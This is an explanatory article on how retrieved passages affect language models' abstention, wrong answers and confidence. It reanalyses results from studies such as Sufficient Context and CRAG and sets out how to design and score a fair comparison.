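# Does retrieved text make language models answer when they should abstain? The evidence on abstention and confidence

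## What is measured: answers, abstentions and confidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system looks for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. This lets a chatbot draw on web pages, company files or events more recent than its training data, and it generally makes answers more accurate. But several research groups have found that a model declines to answer less often when it is given passages than when it isn't, even if the passages lack the answer. Some also report more wrong answers or higher confidence. Other groups have found the reverse. Some of the disagreement is about how models behave, and some arises because researchers count different things under similar names.

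### Two sources for one answer

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words each. One neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar vectors. Another network did the same for the question. The system picked the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's and joined the text of each to the question. A language model then wrote the answer from the combined text.

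Lewis and colleagues trained the search and the model together. Most systems now skip that step and paste the passages into the prompt of a model that has already been trained. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in their experiments at Google for *Sufficient Context*, using a prompt that contained the question, the search results and an instruction to answer using only those results.

A model given retrieved text can answer from that text or from what it learned in training, which Lewis and colleagues call parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters. A model told to use only the text can still draw on its training, and an outside observer often cannot tell which source produced a given answer. Even Lewis and colleagues' early system answered some questions from training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it was correct 11.8% of the time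 when no retrieved document contained the answer, whereas a program that can only copy phrases from documents would have scored zero. To measure what a model can answer from training alone, researchers ask the question without any passages, a condition they call closed-book.

### When a passage is enough

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research post about the same study, gives an example based on the web's "Page Not Found" error. According to a popular story, the error got its number, 404, from a room in a famous laboratory, and the question is which laboratory. One passage in the post puts Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and adds that the room held the central database of error messages. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake or because someone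 moved or deleted it. Both passages are on topic, and a search engine might rank either one highly, but only the CERN passage answers the question.

Joren and colleagues use this difference to define sufficient context. A question has sufficient context if and only if at least one answer to it is plausible given the information in the accompanying passages. Otherwise the context is insufficient, as when the passages are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

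The definition does not require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. It also allows a sufficient passage to be false, as the CERN passage is. Cernipedia's *Room 404*, a page on CERN's wiki, calls the story a myth and reports that Robert Cailliau, who worked on the early web with Tim Berners-Lee, has denied any link to a physical room. A model can therefore follow a sufficient passage and still give a wrong answer.

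Harder cases depend on what a reader may infer. Passages stating that Bob's mother was born in New York do not establish where Bob was born, unless they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. Some studies use a cruder test and check whether the text of the correct answer appears in the passages. On 115 human-labelled examples, Joren and colleagues found that this check matched the labels 81% of the time, compared with 93% for a language model instructed to apply the definition.

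Insufficient context alone does not make abstention the right response. A model that saw the room 404 story in training can answer "CERN" when given only the passage about typing mistakes, and the answer counts as correct. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly from insufficient context, and knowledge from training is only part of the reason. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and a passage may supply one missing fact that the model combines with others it already has. Declining a question that the model could have answered correctly is also an error, usually called over-refusal.

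### Questions that no passage can settle

Context is insufficient when the retrieved passages lack the facts needed for an answer. A better search can fix that, but no search can help with an unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, distinguishes questions with incomplete context from questions with unknown answers by whether adding information would make them answerable. Questions can also rest on a false premise, or leave out something only the asker could supply. One example in the paper is the question of how much prednisone an owner should give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which no web page contains.

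The room 404 question is a borderline case. Google's wording presents as fact that the error is named after the room. Read strictly, that is a false premise, and the best reply would point out the myth. With "according to a popular story" added at the start, the question has an ordinary answer, CERN.

Much of the literature uses "unanswerable" for both situations. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), for example, reviews SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware together. SQuAD 2.0 pairs a paragraph with questions that it does not answer, which is insufficient context. SelfAware contains speculative or subjective questions and questions on which science has no consensus. The unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench include both questions about the unknown and mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

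Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models of their time handled questions with unknown answers well but struggled in all the other categories, including incomplete contexts. A high abstention rate on a dataset like SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when a search returns the wrong passages.

### Right, wrong or withheld

For a question with one accepted answer, researchers classify each response as right, wrong or an abstention, so the shares of the three sum to 100%. Asked about room 404, for example, a model may answer "CERN" (right), "Bell Labs" (wrong) or "I don't know" (an abstention). Many papers call the wrong answers hallucinations.

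Reporting only the share of right answers can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A score based only on right answers counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scores push developers towards models that guess.

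Studies differ in what they count as abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer but then offers a guess, such as "I can't be sure, but it may be CERN". Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, so they could well count this response as one. Joren and colleagues count only "I don't know" and similar replies, and could well mark the same response as correct. Classification errors are another problem, since most studies use another language model to classify responses. The one that Kirichenko and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. A difference of a few percentage points between the abstention rates in two papers may therefore not be meaningful.

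### Three claims that often travel together

The statement that retrieval makes models hallucinate can mean any of these:

- With passages, the model abstains less.
- With passages, the model gives more wrong answers.
- With passages, the model is more confident in the wrong answers it gives.

Rashtchian and Juan make all of these claims in one short passage, under a heading about added context leading to more hallucinations. But each claim can be true without the others. In the invented figures below, one model answers the same 100 questions without passages, with passages from search system A, and with passages from search system B.

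| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Passages from system A | 65 | 15 | 20 | 81% |
| Passages from system B | 35 | 45 | 20 | 44% |

Both search systems cut abstentions from 50 to 20. With system A, wrong answers also fall, because on balance the lost abstentions became right answers. With system B, most of them became wrong answers. Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions sum to 100%, so a fall in abstentions must equal the combined rise in right and wrong answers, but this doesn't determine how much each of those changes. System A's pattern occurs in real data. When Joren and colleagues gave passages to a small Mistral model on a set of multi-step questions, abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% and wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%.

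The number of wrong answers can also rise while the number of abstentions stays the same, if false or misleading passages lead the model away from right answers it would have given from its training. It can rise, too, when the model attempts more questions, even if its answers are no less reliable. A model that answered 80 questions instead of 50, and was right 60% of the time in both cases, would give 32 wrong answers instead of 20.

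Totals can also hide the fault. Suppose that system A retrieved passages that were insufficient for 30 of its 100 questions, and that the model's wrong answers rose from 6 to 12 on those 30 but fell from 14 to 3 on the other 70. The table would still show a drop from 20 to 15. Measuring whether passages lead a model to answer when it should abstain requires looking at the 30 separately.

Whether a change is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In the invented table, system B gets more right answers than the system with no passages, 35 to 30, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores lower, −10 to 10. Kalai and colleagues give a general rule for scoring in which a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is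 75% for a penalty of three points. In the table, system A improves on no passages whatever the penalty, while system B does so only if the penalty is less than a fifth of what a right answer earns.

### Confidence and calibration

None of these counts measures confidence. A model could answer "Bell Labs" with and without passages, and put its chance of being right at 55% in one case and 90% in the other, and every number in the table would stay the same. Abstentions could also fall with no change in confidence, for instance because the instructions that came with the passages asked for an answer. Joren and colleagues suggest only that the drop in abstention "may arise" from increased confidence, and the abstention counts behind this suggestion cannot confirm it.

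Many methods for producing abstention tie it directly to confidence. Wen and colleagues describe systems that estimate how likely an answer is to be right and withhold it if the estimate falls below a set threshold. In these systems, anything that raises confidence reduces abstention. An ordinary chatbot need not work this way, so researchers have to measure its confidence separately. The simplest method is to ask the model to state a probability along with its answer.

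Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. The usual example, also given in *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, is a weather forecaster who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated model states 80% confidence, its answers are right about 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a model that has learned very little can still be well calibrated if it states low confidence or abstains.

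Higher confidence in wrong answers is therefore not always a fault. Suppose the model in the table states 60% confidence in every answer without passages and 81% in every answer with passages from system A. Both figures match its accuracy, so it is well calibrated in both conditions. Its confidence in wrong answers still rises from 60% to 81%, because it cannot identify in advance which answers will be wrong. If it also stated 81% with passages from system B, where only 44% of its answers are right, it would be badly overconfident. Average confidence in wrong answers would be 81% with either system, so detecting the overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy.

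## How to design a fair test

A fair test gives one model the same questions several times and changes only the passages. It needs four conditions: no passages, off-topic passages, on-topic passages without enough information to answer the question, and passages with enough. The hardest part is keeping everything else the same, especially the instructions and the questions.

### The four conditions

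The table shows what the model might receive with the room 404 question, and what each condition adds to the one above it.

| Condition | Passage supplied | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages (closed-book) | None | – | – |
| Off-topic | The number of cubs in a tiger's litter | No passages | The effect of any retrieved text in the prompt |
| On-topic but insufficient | What a 404 error means | Off-topic | The effect of text that looks relevant |
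| Sufficient | Room 404 at CERN and its database | On-topic but insufficient | The effect of having the answer in the text |

The main comparison is between no passages and on-topic but insufficient passages. It shows whether poor search results make a model answer when it would otherwise abstain. If abstention falls as much with off-topic passages as with on-topic ones, any text is enough to cause the fall. The condition with sufficient passages identifies models that abstain whatever they read, which would look cautious in the other conditions.

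The closed-book condition is easy to leave out, but the results of the other conditions are hard to interpret without it. *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a benchmark derived from electronic health records, includes 1,500 questions about facts that the records do not state, so the right response is always to abstain. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.2% of them with the full patient context and 31.5% with no context, so the context did not make it answer more often. Claude Haiku answered only 9.3% with the context and all of them without it.

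A tester can draw on-topic but insufficient passages from real search results. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this for 1,000 questions by discarding the source passages and any passage containing an accepted answer, then keeping the five highest-ranked of the rest. Some of these may still give the answer in other words, so a person or a model judge should check a sample. Off-topic passages can come from other questions in the same field, which keeps their length and style similar. *Cartridges++* (2026), a study of compressed model memory, used this approach, pairing documents with questions about unrelated documents from the same field. To make a sufficient set, the tester can replace one passage in the insufficient set with one that gives the answer, or replace more than one if the question takes several steps.

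The amount of text should stay the same, because it can affect abstention by itself. The four models in *ClinTraceBench* abstained on 88–99% of the questions when the prompt contained only the patient's last visit, but on 70–91% when it contained the full context. The order of the passages should be random. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a true statement and a false one together, on questions the models could answer unaided. The models chose the false answer 4% of the time when the true statement came first and 38% when the false one came first.

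A fair test should put false passages in a separate condition, because answering from a false passage is a different error from failing to notice that information is missing. When allowed to abstain, the three small models that Setiawan tested answered at most 1% of questions if no passage contained the answer, but 42% on average if one passage supported a wrong answer. A few false passages in the insufficient-information condition could therefore account for much of an apparent effect.

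### The same instruction throughout

Changing the instruction can have a larger effect than changing the passages. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, a stricter instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78% with the same passages. If the closed-book prompt and the prompt with passages contain different instructions, the test cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the passages.

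Many RAG systems tell the model to answer only from the context. This instruction has no closed-book equivalent because, taken literally, it would make the model abstain on every question when there are no passages. If the tester drops it from the closed-book prompt, the model is allowed to use its training only in that condition. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, a study of tampered passages, calls the instruction undefined without context. Fasolino's closed-book prompt instead told the model to answer from its own knowledge, and Fasolino warns that the conditions are therefore not strictly matched. When asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book and "Not enough information" with passages. Both answers followed the instructions, so the extra abstention is weak evidence about the effect of passages.

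A mismatch can also bias the result in the other direction. Joren and colleagues print two well-matched prompts for Mistral. One tells the model to answer from its own knowledge and the other from the given document, but both tell it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. Their step-by-step prompt for questions with passages does not mention abstaining. Comparing that prompt with Mistral's closed-book prompt would probably show a drop in abstention even if the passages had no effect.

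The safest choice is an instruction that makes sense in every condition, such as "Answer the question, using your own knowledge and any passages below. If you do not know the answer, reply 'I don't know'." In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave no instruction about how to use the passages, and their closed-book prompt was the same template with nothing after the answer options. A company whose product must answer only from the context can still test an instruction to do so, but only across the three conditions that have passages.

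Models must also have the same way to abstain in all four conditions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test in which models gave false answers to 17–100% of questions after researchers removed the correct answers. Adding a "none" option lowered the range to 10–56% on the same questions. A test may offer such an option or leave models to abstain unprompted, as *Cartridges++* did.

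### The same questions in each comparison

Search tends to fail on particular kinds of question, perhaps those about obscure people or those that take several steps, and a model may find the same questions hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model working closed-book answers 5 of 60 easy questions and 20 of 40 hard ones wrongly. Search finds sufficient passages only for the easy questions, and no passage changes any of the model's answers. The error rate is 25% closed-book over all 100 questions and 50% with insufficient passages, but this doubling is purely a selection effect, because the second rate covers only the hard questions.

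Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two figures cover different sets of questions. In the underlying study, Joren and colleagues divided only the results with passages by sufficiency, so the no-context figure covers all the questions. However, differences between the two sets cannot explain the whole rise. Of the study's three datasets, FreshQA has the smallest share of questions with insufficient context, 22.6%. Even if all of Gemma's no-context errors fell within a share that small, its error rate there would be about 45% (10.2 ÷ 0.226), which is 21 points below 66.1%. The rise on matched questions could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 66 points.

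The remedy is to report closed-book results for exactly the questions in the insufficient group. Setiawan faced a similar problem with misleading passages, which the software could construct for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. Those questions were easier than the rest. With good passages, the models' accuracy on them was 23 percentage points higher in one dataset and 11 in the other. Setiawan therefore compared missing and misleading evidence only within the 532. Preparing all four conditions for every question avoids the problem.

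Questions that the model can answer from training should also be handled separately, because abstaining on them is over-refusal. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes models that, when given irrelevant documents, refuse questions they would otherwise get right. A test of well-known facts may also be unable to detect whether retrieved text makes a model abstain less. Fasolino's model never abstained closed-book, so adding passages could not have lowered its abstention rate.

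A tester can find the known questions by asking each one closed-book several times, since a single right answer may be luck, particularly in a multiple-choice test. When Wang and colleagues rearranged the options for 200 questions, the models were right under all three arrangements on only 62% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The tester should use separate runs for sorting the questions and for the comparison. Otherwise closed-book accuracy on the "known" questions will be 100% by construction, and random variation alone will make accuracy fall when passages are added.

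### Scoring the replies

The easiest way to detect abstention is to search each reply for set phrases. Fasolino used seven, including "not enough information", "unclear" and "don't know". Such a list would wrongly count "The story's origin is unclear, but the laboratory was CERN" as an abstention. A more serious problem is that passages can change how a model words an abstention. It might reply "I don't know" closed-book and "The documents don't mention a laboratory" with passages. Fasolino's list would catch only the closed-book reply, so abstention would appear to fall even though the model abstained both times.

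A model judge handles varied wording better. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run their own searches. Three judges agreed on 92.3% of abstention decisions, and the study's own judge matched human decisions 84% of the time. The judge needs a fixed rule for hedged guesses, which studies count differently, and should not be told which condition a reply came from. Setiawan needed no judge because the models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain".

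String matching also marks some right answers as wrong. On one dataset with sufficient context, Joren and colleagues scored Gemini 1.5 Pro at 60.1% with string matching and 83.4% with a model judge. String matching rejected "August 13, 1896", for example, because the reference answer put the day first.

Abstaining less often is not always a fault, even when the passages are insufficient. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure when the passages lack the answer, which suits a product that must rely on its documents. That rule is too strict for judging whether passages make a model less reliable, because the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. A test therefore has to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each condition.

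Readers can also mistake a relative change for a change in percentage points. Xie and colleagues report that search lowered correct abstention on unanswerable questions by 12.8%. The average fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, which is 7 percentage points, or 12.8% of the starting figure. Confusing the two would make the drop look nearly twice as large as it was.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester asks a model 200 questions, first closed-book and then with on-topic but insufficient passages, using the same instruction. The model abstains on 120 questions closed-book and on 70 with passages. Matching the replies question by question gives this table:

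| | Abstains with passages | Answers with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains closed-book | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Answers closed-book | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Abstention fell by 50 questions, or 25 percentage points. But models can reply differently when given the same prompt again, so the tester needs to know whether chance could produce a fall this large. The tester can check this with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, which uses only the questions on which the model's behaviour changed. There were 80 of these. The model switched from abstaining to answering on 65 and from answering to abstaining on 15.

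If passages had no overall effect on abstention, a question that changed would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, like a coin toss. Of 80 such questions, about 40 would move towards an answer, with a variance of 80 × ½ × ½ = 20. The observed 65 is 25 above that expectation. Squaring the excess and dividing by the variance gives 625/20 = 31.25. In general, if *b* questions move one way and *c* the other, the expected number is (*b* + *c*)/2 and the variance is (*b* + *c*)/4. The excess is (*b* − *c*)/2, and the formula simplifies to:

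(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (65 − 15)²/(65 + 15) = 31.25

If there were no real effect, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests and reach 31.25 or more in about two of every 100 million, so chance is a very poor explanation for the fall. The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 33 percentage points.

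Lopsided changes in the results exposed a mistake in Fasolino's experiments. In a comparison meant to involve no tampering, 14 questions went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right. A reviewer thought this was too uneven to be random variation, and the supposedly clean condition turned out to contain a tampered passage. When Fasolino later compared 147 pairs of runs with identical prompts, only one pair had one right answer and one wrong answer.

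The calculation assumes the questions are independent, so three runs of the same 200 questions do not count as 600. It also becomes less reliable when few questions change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a version called the mid-*p* test, which uses exact coin-toss probabilities and performed well in small samples.

McNemar's test on abstentions cannot show whether the extra answers did any harm. For that, the tester has to split them into right and wrong:

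| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 30 | 50 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Insufficient passages | 35 | 95 | 70 | 26.9% |

With passages, the model gave 50 more answers, a net increase of 5 right and 45 wrong. If it had answered 130 questions at its closed-book accuracy, about 81 answers would have been wrong. So about 31 of the 45 extra wrong answers come from answering more often, and the other 14 from being right less often when it answered. The model would score higher with passages only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than a ninth of the credit for a right one.

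The tester can test the rise in wrong answers by applying McNemar's formula again, using the number of questions that became wrong and the number that stopped being wrong. The totals of 50 and 95 don't provide these counts, so a study should publish its results for each question.

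## Comparing the same models with and without passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. The share fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, these figures come from more than one dataset, and the two figures for a model may cover different questions. The study's best evidence of harm is a rise in wrong answers from Google's Gemma model, though a change of instructions could explain some of the rise. CRAG, a benchmark from Meta, used nearly the same instructions with and without passages, and all eight models it tested gave more wrong answers when they had passages.

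### How Joren and colleagues ran the experiment

The main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Gemma 2 27B, with questions from three datasets. These model versions came out between May and August 2024, so they are now more than two years old.

| Dataset | Questions used | Passages | Sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 452 time-sensitive questions | Web pages listed in the dataset as support for the answers | 77.4% |
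| Musique | 500 questions, each built from two to four simpler ones | 20 snippets supplied with each question | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA | 500 questions that take one or more steps | The top five results of a Wikipedia search | About 44% |

The researchers cut the passages for each question at 6,000 tokens, roughly 4,500 English words. Raising the limit to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference to the share of questions with sufficient context, so the cut does not explain why so many questions lacked it.

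Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context as sufficient or insufficient. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, work through them and then give a label. The prompt also included one worked example, a question about the year the publisher of a railway safety booklet by Roald Dahl ceased to exist. The example's context names the publisher and gives its dates, so it is sufficient even though no sentence answers the question directly.

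Gemini's labels matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 examples. People agreed with 93.5% of its "sufficient" labels (precision), and it found 93.5% of the contexts that people considered sufficient (recall). These figures are consistent with four contexts wrongly labelled sufficient and four wrongly labelled insufficient. The examples came from FreshQA and three other datasets, but not from Musique or HotpotQA, so Gemini's accuracy on those two is less certain.

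Gemini, one of the models tested, also classified every reply, including its own, as right, wrong or an abstention.

### Where the abstention figures come from

The paper's text doesn't name a dataset for the three falls in abstention, but the percentages narrow it down if the researchers dropped no replies. Musique and HotpotQA percentages are out of 500 questions, so they must be multiples of 0.2%. Claude's closed-book 84.1% therefore can't come from either, but it fits 380 of FreshQA's 452 questions. GPT-4o's 34.4% is 172 out of 500, and no whole number of FreshQA questions gives it, so it must come from Musique or HotpotQA. Gemini's 100% appears in the caption to the paper's FreshQA results.

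GPT-4o's abstentions fell only slightly, from 172 without passages to 156 with them, if both of its figures cover all 500 questions. That difference of 16 is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if GPT-4o switched between abstaining and answering on at most 66 questions. The paper doesn't report how many switched, so the fall may be due to chance.

It is harder to tell which questions Claude's 52% covers. That figure and the share of questions Claude answered correctly with passages add up to more than 100% on each of the three datasets, so the 52% can hardly be a share of a whole dataset. It may cover only questions with insufficient context. FreshQA has 102 of these, and 53 out of 102 is 52.0%.

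In that case, the comparison is between all 452 questions and the 102 with the poorest passages. Claude answered 72 questions closed-book. If none of the 72 were among the 102, abstention on those 102 fell from 100% to 52%. If all of them were, it rose from 29% to 52%. A rise is unlikely, because most of the 72 would have to be among the 102, which are less than a quarter of the dataset. But the size of the fall is unknown.

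### Gemini's fall from 100%

Gemini's closed-book figure avoids this problem because the model abstained on every FreshQA question, so its abstention rate was also 100% on any subset. It still matters whether the 18.6% with passages covers all of FreshQA or only the questions with insufficient context.

If Gemini's abstention rate covers all 452 questions, it abstained on 84 of them. A model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would have abstained on 102, or 22.6%. Most of the steep fall in abstention would then be what a good RAG system should produce.

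There would also be few wrong answers. Gemini was right on 42 of the 102 questions with insufficient context (41.2%), so it could have answered at most 60 of them wrongly, or 13.3% of the dataset. The true number would be much lower, because an overall abstention rate of 18.6% and Gemini's accuracy on the questions with sufficient context leave room for wrong answers on only about 3% of all questions.

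Now suppose that the 18.6% covers only the 102 questions with insufficient context, as Claude's 52% may. Gemini would then have abstained on 19 of them, answered 42 correctly and answered 41 incorrectly. Without passages, it had abstained on all 102. The passages would therefore have added almost one wrong answer for every right one, a clear case of retrieved text making a model answer when it should abstain.

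This narrower reading better fits Joren and colleagues' remark that, when the context was sufficient, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. If 18.6% covered the whole dataset, Gemini would have abstained on at least 24 questions with sufficient context, since at most 60 of its 84 abstentions could be on the other questions. Yet it would have given only about 14 wrong answers in total. "Usually" allows for exceptions, however, so this doesn't settle the matter.

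Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. If the labeller made mistakes on FreshQA at the same rates as on the human-labelled examples, about 23 of the 102 "insufficient" contexts were really sufficient. Abstaining on one of those would be an over-refusal, and a wrong answer would be a reading error. The same rates would mean that only about 14 of Musique's 277 "insufficient" contexts were mislabelled.

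The 100% abstention rate without passages is odd. The paper's caption suggests that the model abstained because the answers change over time, which is plausible for many of the questions. But the paper doesn't print the closed-book prompt for the main models. When the researchers supplied passages, they instructed the models to use only the search results, and a model given the same instruction with no results might well decline every question. The scoring could also have contributed. A program extracted whatever followed "The answer is:", and the researchers counted blank results as abstentions, so a closed-book reply in another format might have counted as one. Either problem would make Gemini look more cautious without passages than it is, and so exaggerate the fall in abstention when passages were added.

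### Gemma's wrong answers

The figures for Gemma measure harm more directly. It gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan don't name the dataset, but it is probably Musique, where 183 wrong answers to the 277 questions with insufficient context would give 66.1%. No whole number out of FreshQA's 102 such questions gives that percentage. HotpotQA has a similar share of insufficient contexts to Musique, so this arithmetic can't rule it out, but Joren and colleagues describe it as the exception to Gemma's tendency to give many more wrong answers than the other models.

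If the dataset is Musique, the closed-book 10.2% is 51 wrong answers out of 500. Even if all 51 were among the 277 questions with insufficient context, the closed-book error rate on those questions would be 18.4%. The error rate on the same questions would then rise by at least 48 percentage points when passages are added. If the dataset is unknown, the rise could be as small as 21 points.

The counts support the same conclusion. Gemma gave at least 183 wrong answers with passages and 51 without, so with passages it wrongly answered at least 132 questions that it had not answered wrongly without them. Neither chance nor differences between the questions can explain this increase.

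The prompt with passages never offered "I don't know" as a reply. If Gemma's closed-book prompt did, as Mistral's did, some of the 132 could be due to this difference in instructions and not to the passages.

### Mistral and Llama with matched instructions

The same paper contains a comparison without this weakness. As baselines for an experiment in training models to abstain, Joren and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without passages. The prompts offered "I don't know" as an answer in both conditions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without passages, then the percentage with them.

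| Model and dataset | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6 → 28.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 | 29.8 → 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 60.4 → 44.2 | 7.6 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8 → 19.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 | 76.4 → 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 24.2 → 22.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 |

With passages, abstention fell in three of the four comparisons, and wrong answers also fell in three. Wrong answers rose only for Llama on Musique, by 6 percentage points. This is the only row that matches how Joren and colleagues summarise their main result in slides about the study, as models hallucinating more with RAG. Right answers in that row rose by 16.8 points, so the passages improved the overall score unless the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly three times the credit for a right one.

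The Llama rows are slightly weaker evidence because the abstract published with Joren and colleagues' 2025 conference paper names Llama 3.1, but the final version of the paper does not include the model.

These results are compatible with Gemma's because the table combines questions with sufficient and insufficient context. More than half of the Musique questions had insufficient context, and wrong answers could have risen on those while falling on the others. Mistral's error rate also had less room to rise than Llama's, because without passages Mistral was already wrong on 63.6% of Musique questions, while Llama abstained on 76.4%. Across all questions in the table, lower abstention often came with fewer wrong answers when the instructions were matched.

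### Results on human-labelled passages

Joren and colleagues also tested models on the 115 examples that people had labelled, which avoids the automatic labeller's mistakes. Just over 50 of these had insufficient context, and the models abstained on 50–73% of them. So none of the models was wrong more often than it abstained on these examples, in contrast to the paper's general finding that models given insufficient context tend to give wrong answers more often than they abstain.

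The difference may come from the questions. According to the paper, the tendency is strongest for questions that take several steps. Musique consists entirely of these, whereas the human-labelled set includes simpler ones. The researchers did make the human-labelled set harder by deliberately including passages that are closely related to the question but don't answer it. However, the set has only about 50 cases, so an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A model's rejection rate on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate on another, even when the passages are insufficient in both.

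### CRAG's eight models

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison, with better-matched instructions, in the *Comprehensive RAG Benchmark* (*CRAG*). They tested eight models on 1,335 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge. Both the closed-book prompt and the prompt with passages told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The main difference was that the prompt with passages also warned that the references "may or may not help answer the question". If that warning had any effect, it should have made the models more careful with the passages.

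For the basic test, the researchers supplied each question with up to five web pages, picked at random from the top ten search results. Two models, ChatGPT and Llama 3 70B, classified the replies. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, and the researchers averaged the two classifications to limit any bias towards a judge's own answers. Both judges matched the human labels on every abstention checked. The table again gives the closed-book percentage first.

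| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5 → 35.9 | 13.5 → 28.2 | 53.0 → 35.9 | 71 → 56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.3 → 35.6 | 28.9 → 31.1 | 38.8 → 33.3 | 53 → 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 → 28.5 | 33.8 → 45.6 | 42.6 → 25.9 | 41 → 38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.3 → 29.3 | 28.7 → 61.0 | 49.0 → 9.7 | 44 → 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 16.4 | 78.4 → 83.1 | 6.7 → 0.5 | 16 → 16 |
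| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.8 → 33.6 | 27.0 → 44.4 | 52.1 → 22.0 | 44 → 43 |
| Falcon 40B | 10.8 → 21.9 | 41.9 → 55.5 | 47.3 → 22.5 | 20 → 28 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 9.4 → 27.5 | 8.7 → 36.5 | 81.9 → 36.0 | 52 → 43 |

With passages, every model abstained less and gave more right and more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers rose by between 2.2 percentage points (Llama 3 70B) and 32.3 (Llama 2 70B). The paper doesn't report how the answers to individual questions changed, but even under the least favourable assumption about those changes, the rise in wrong answers is statistically significant by McNemar's test for seven of the models. Only the rise for Llama 3 70B could be due to chance.

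GPT-4 Turbo was the most reliable model without passages. Adding them lowered its abstention rate by 17.1 percentage points, with right answers rising by 2.4 points and wrong answers by 14.7. The passages would therefore improve its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a sixth of the credit for a right one. Yang and colleagues subtract a full point for each wrong answer. Under that scoring, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 20.0 to 7.7, and Llama 3 70B was the only one of the eight models to score higher with passages.

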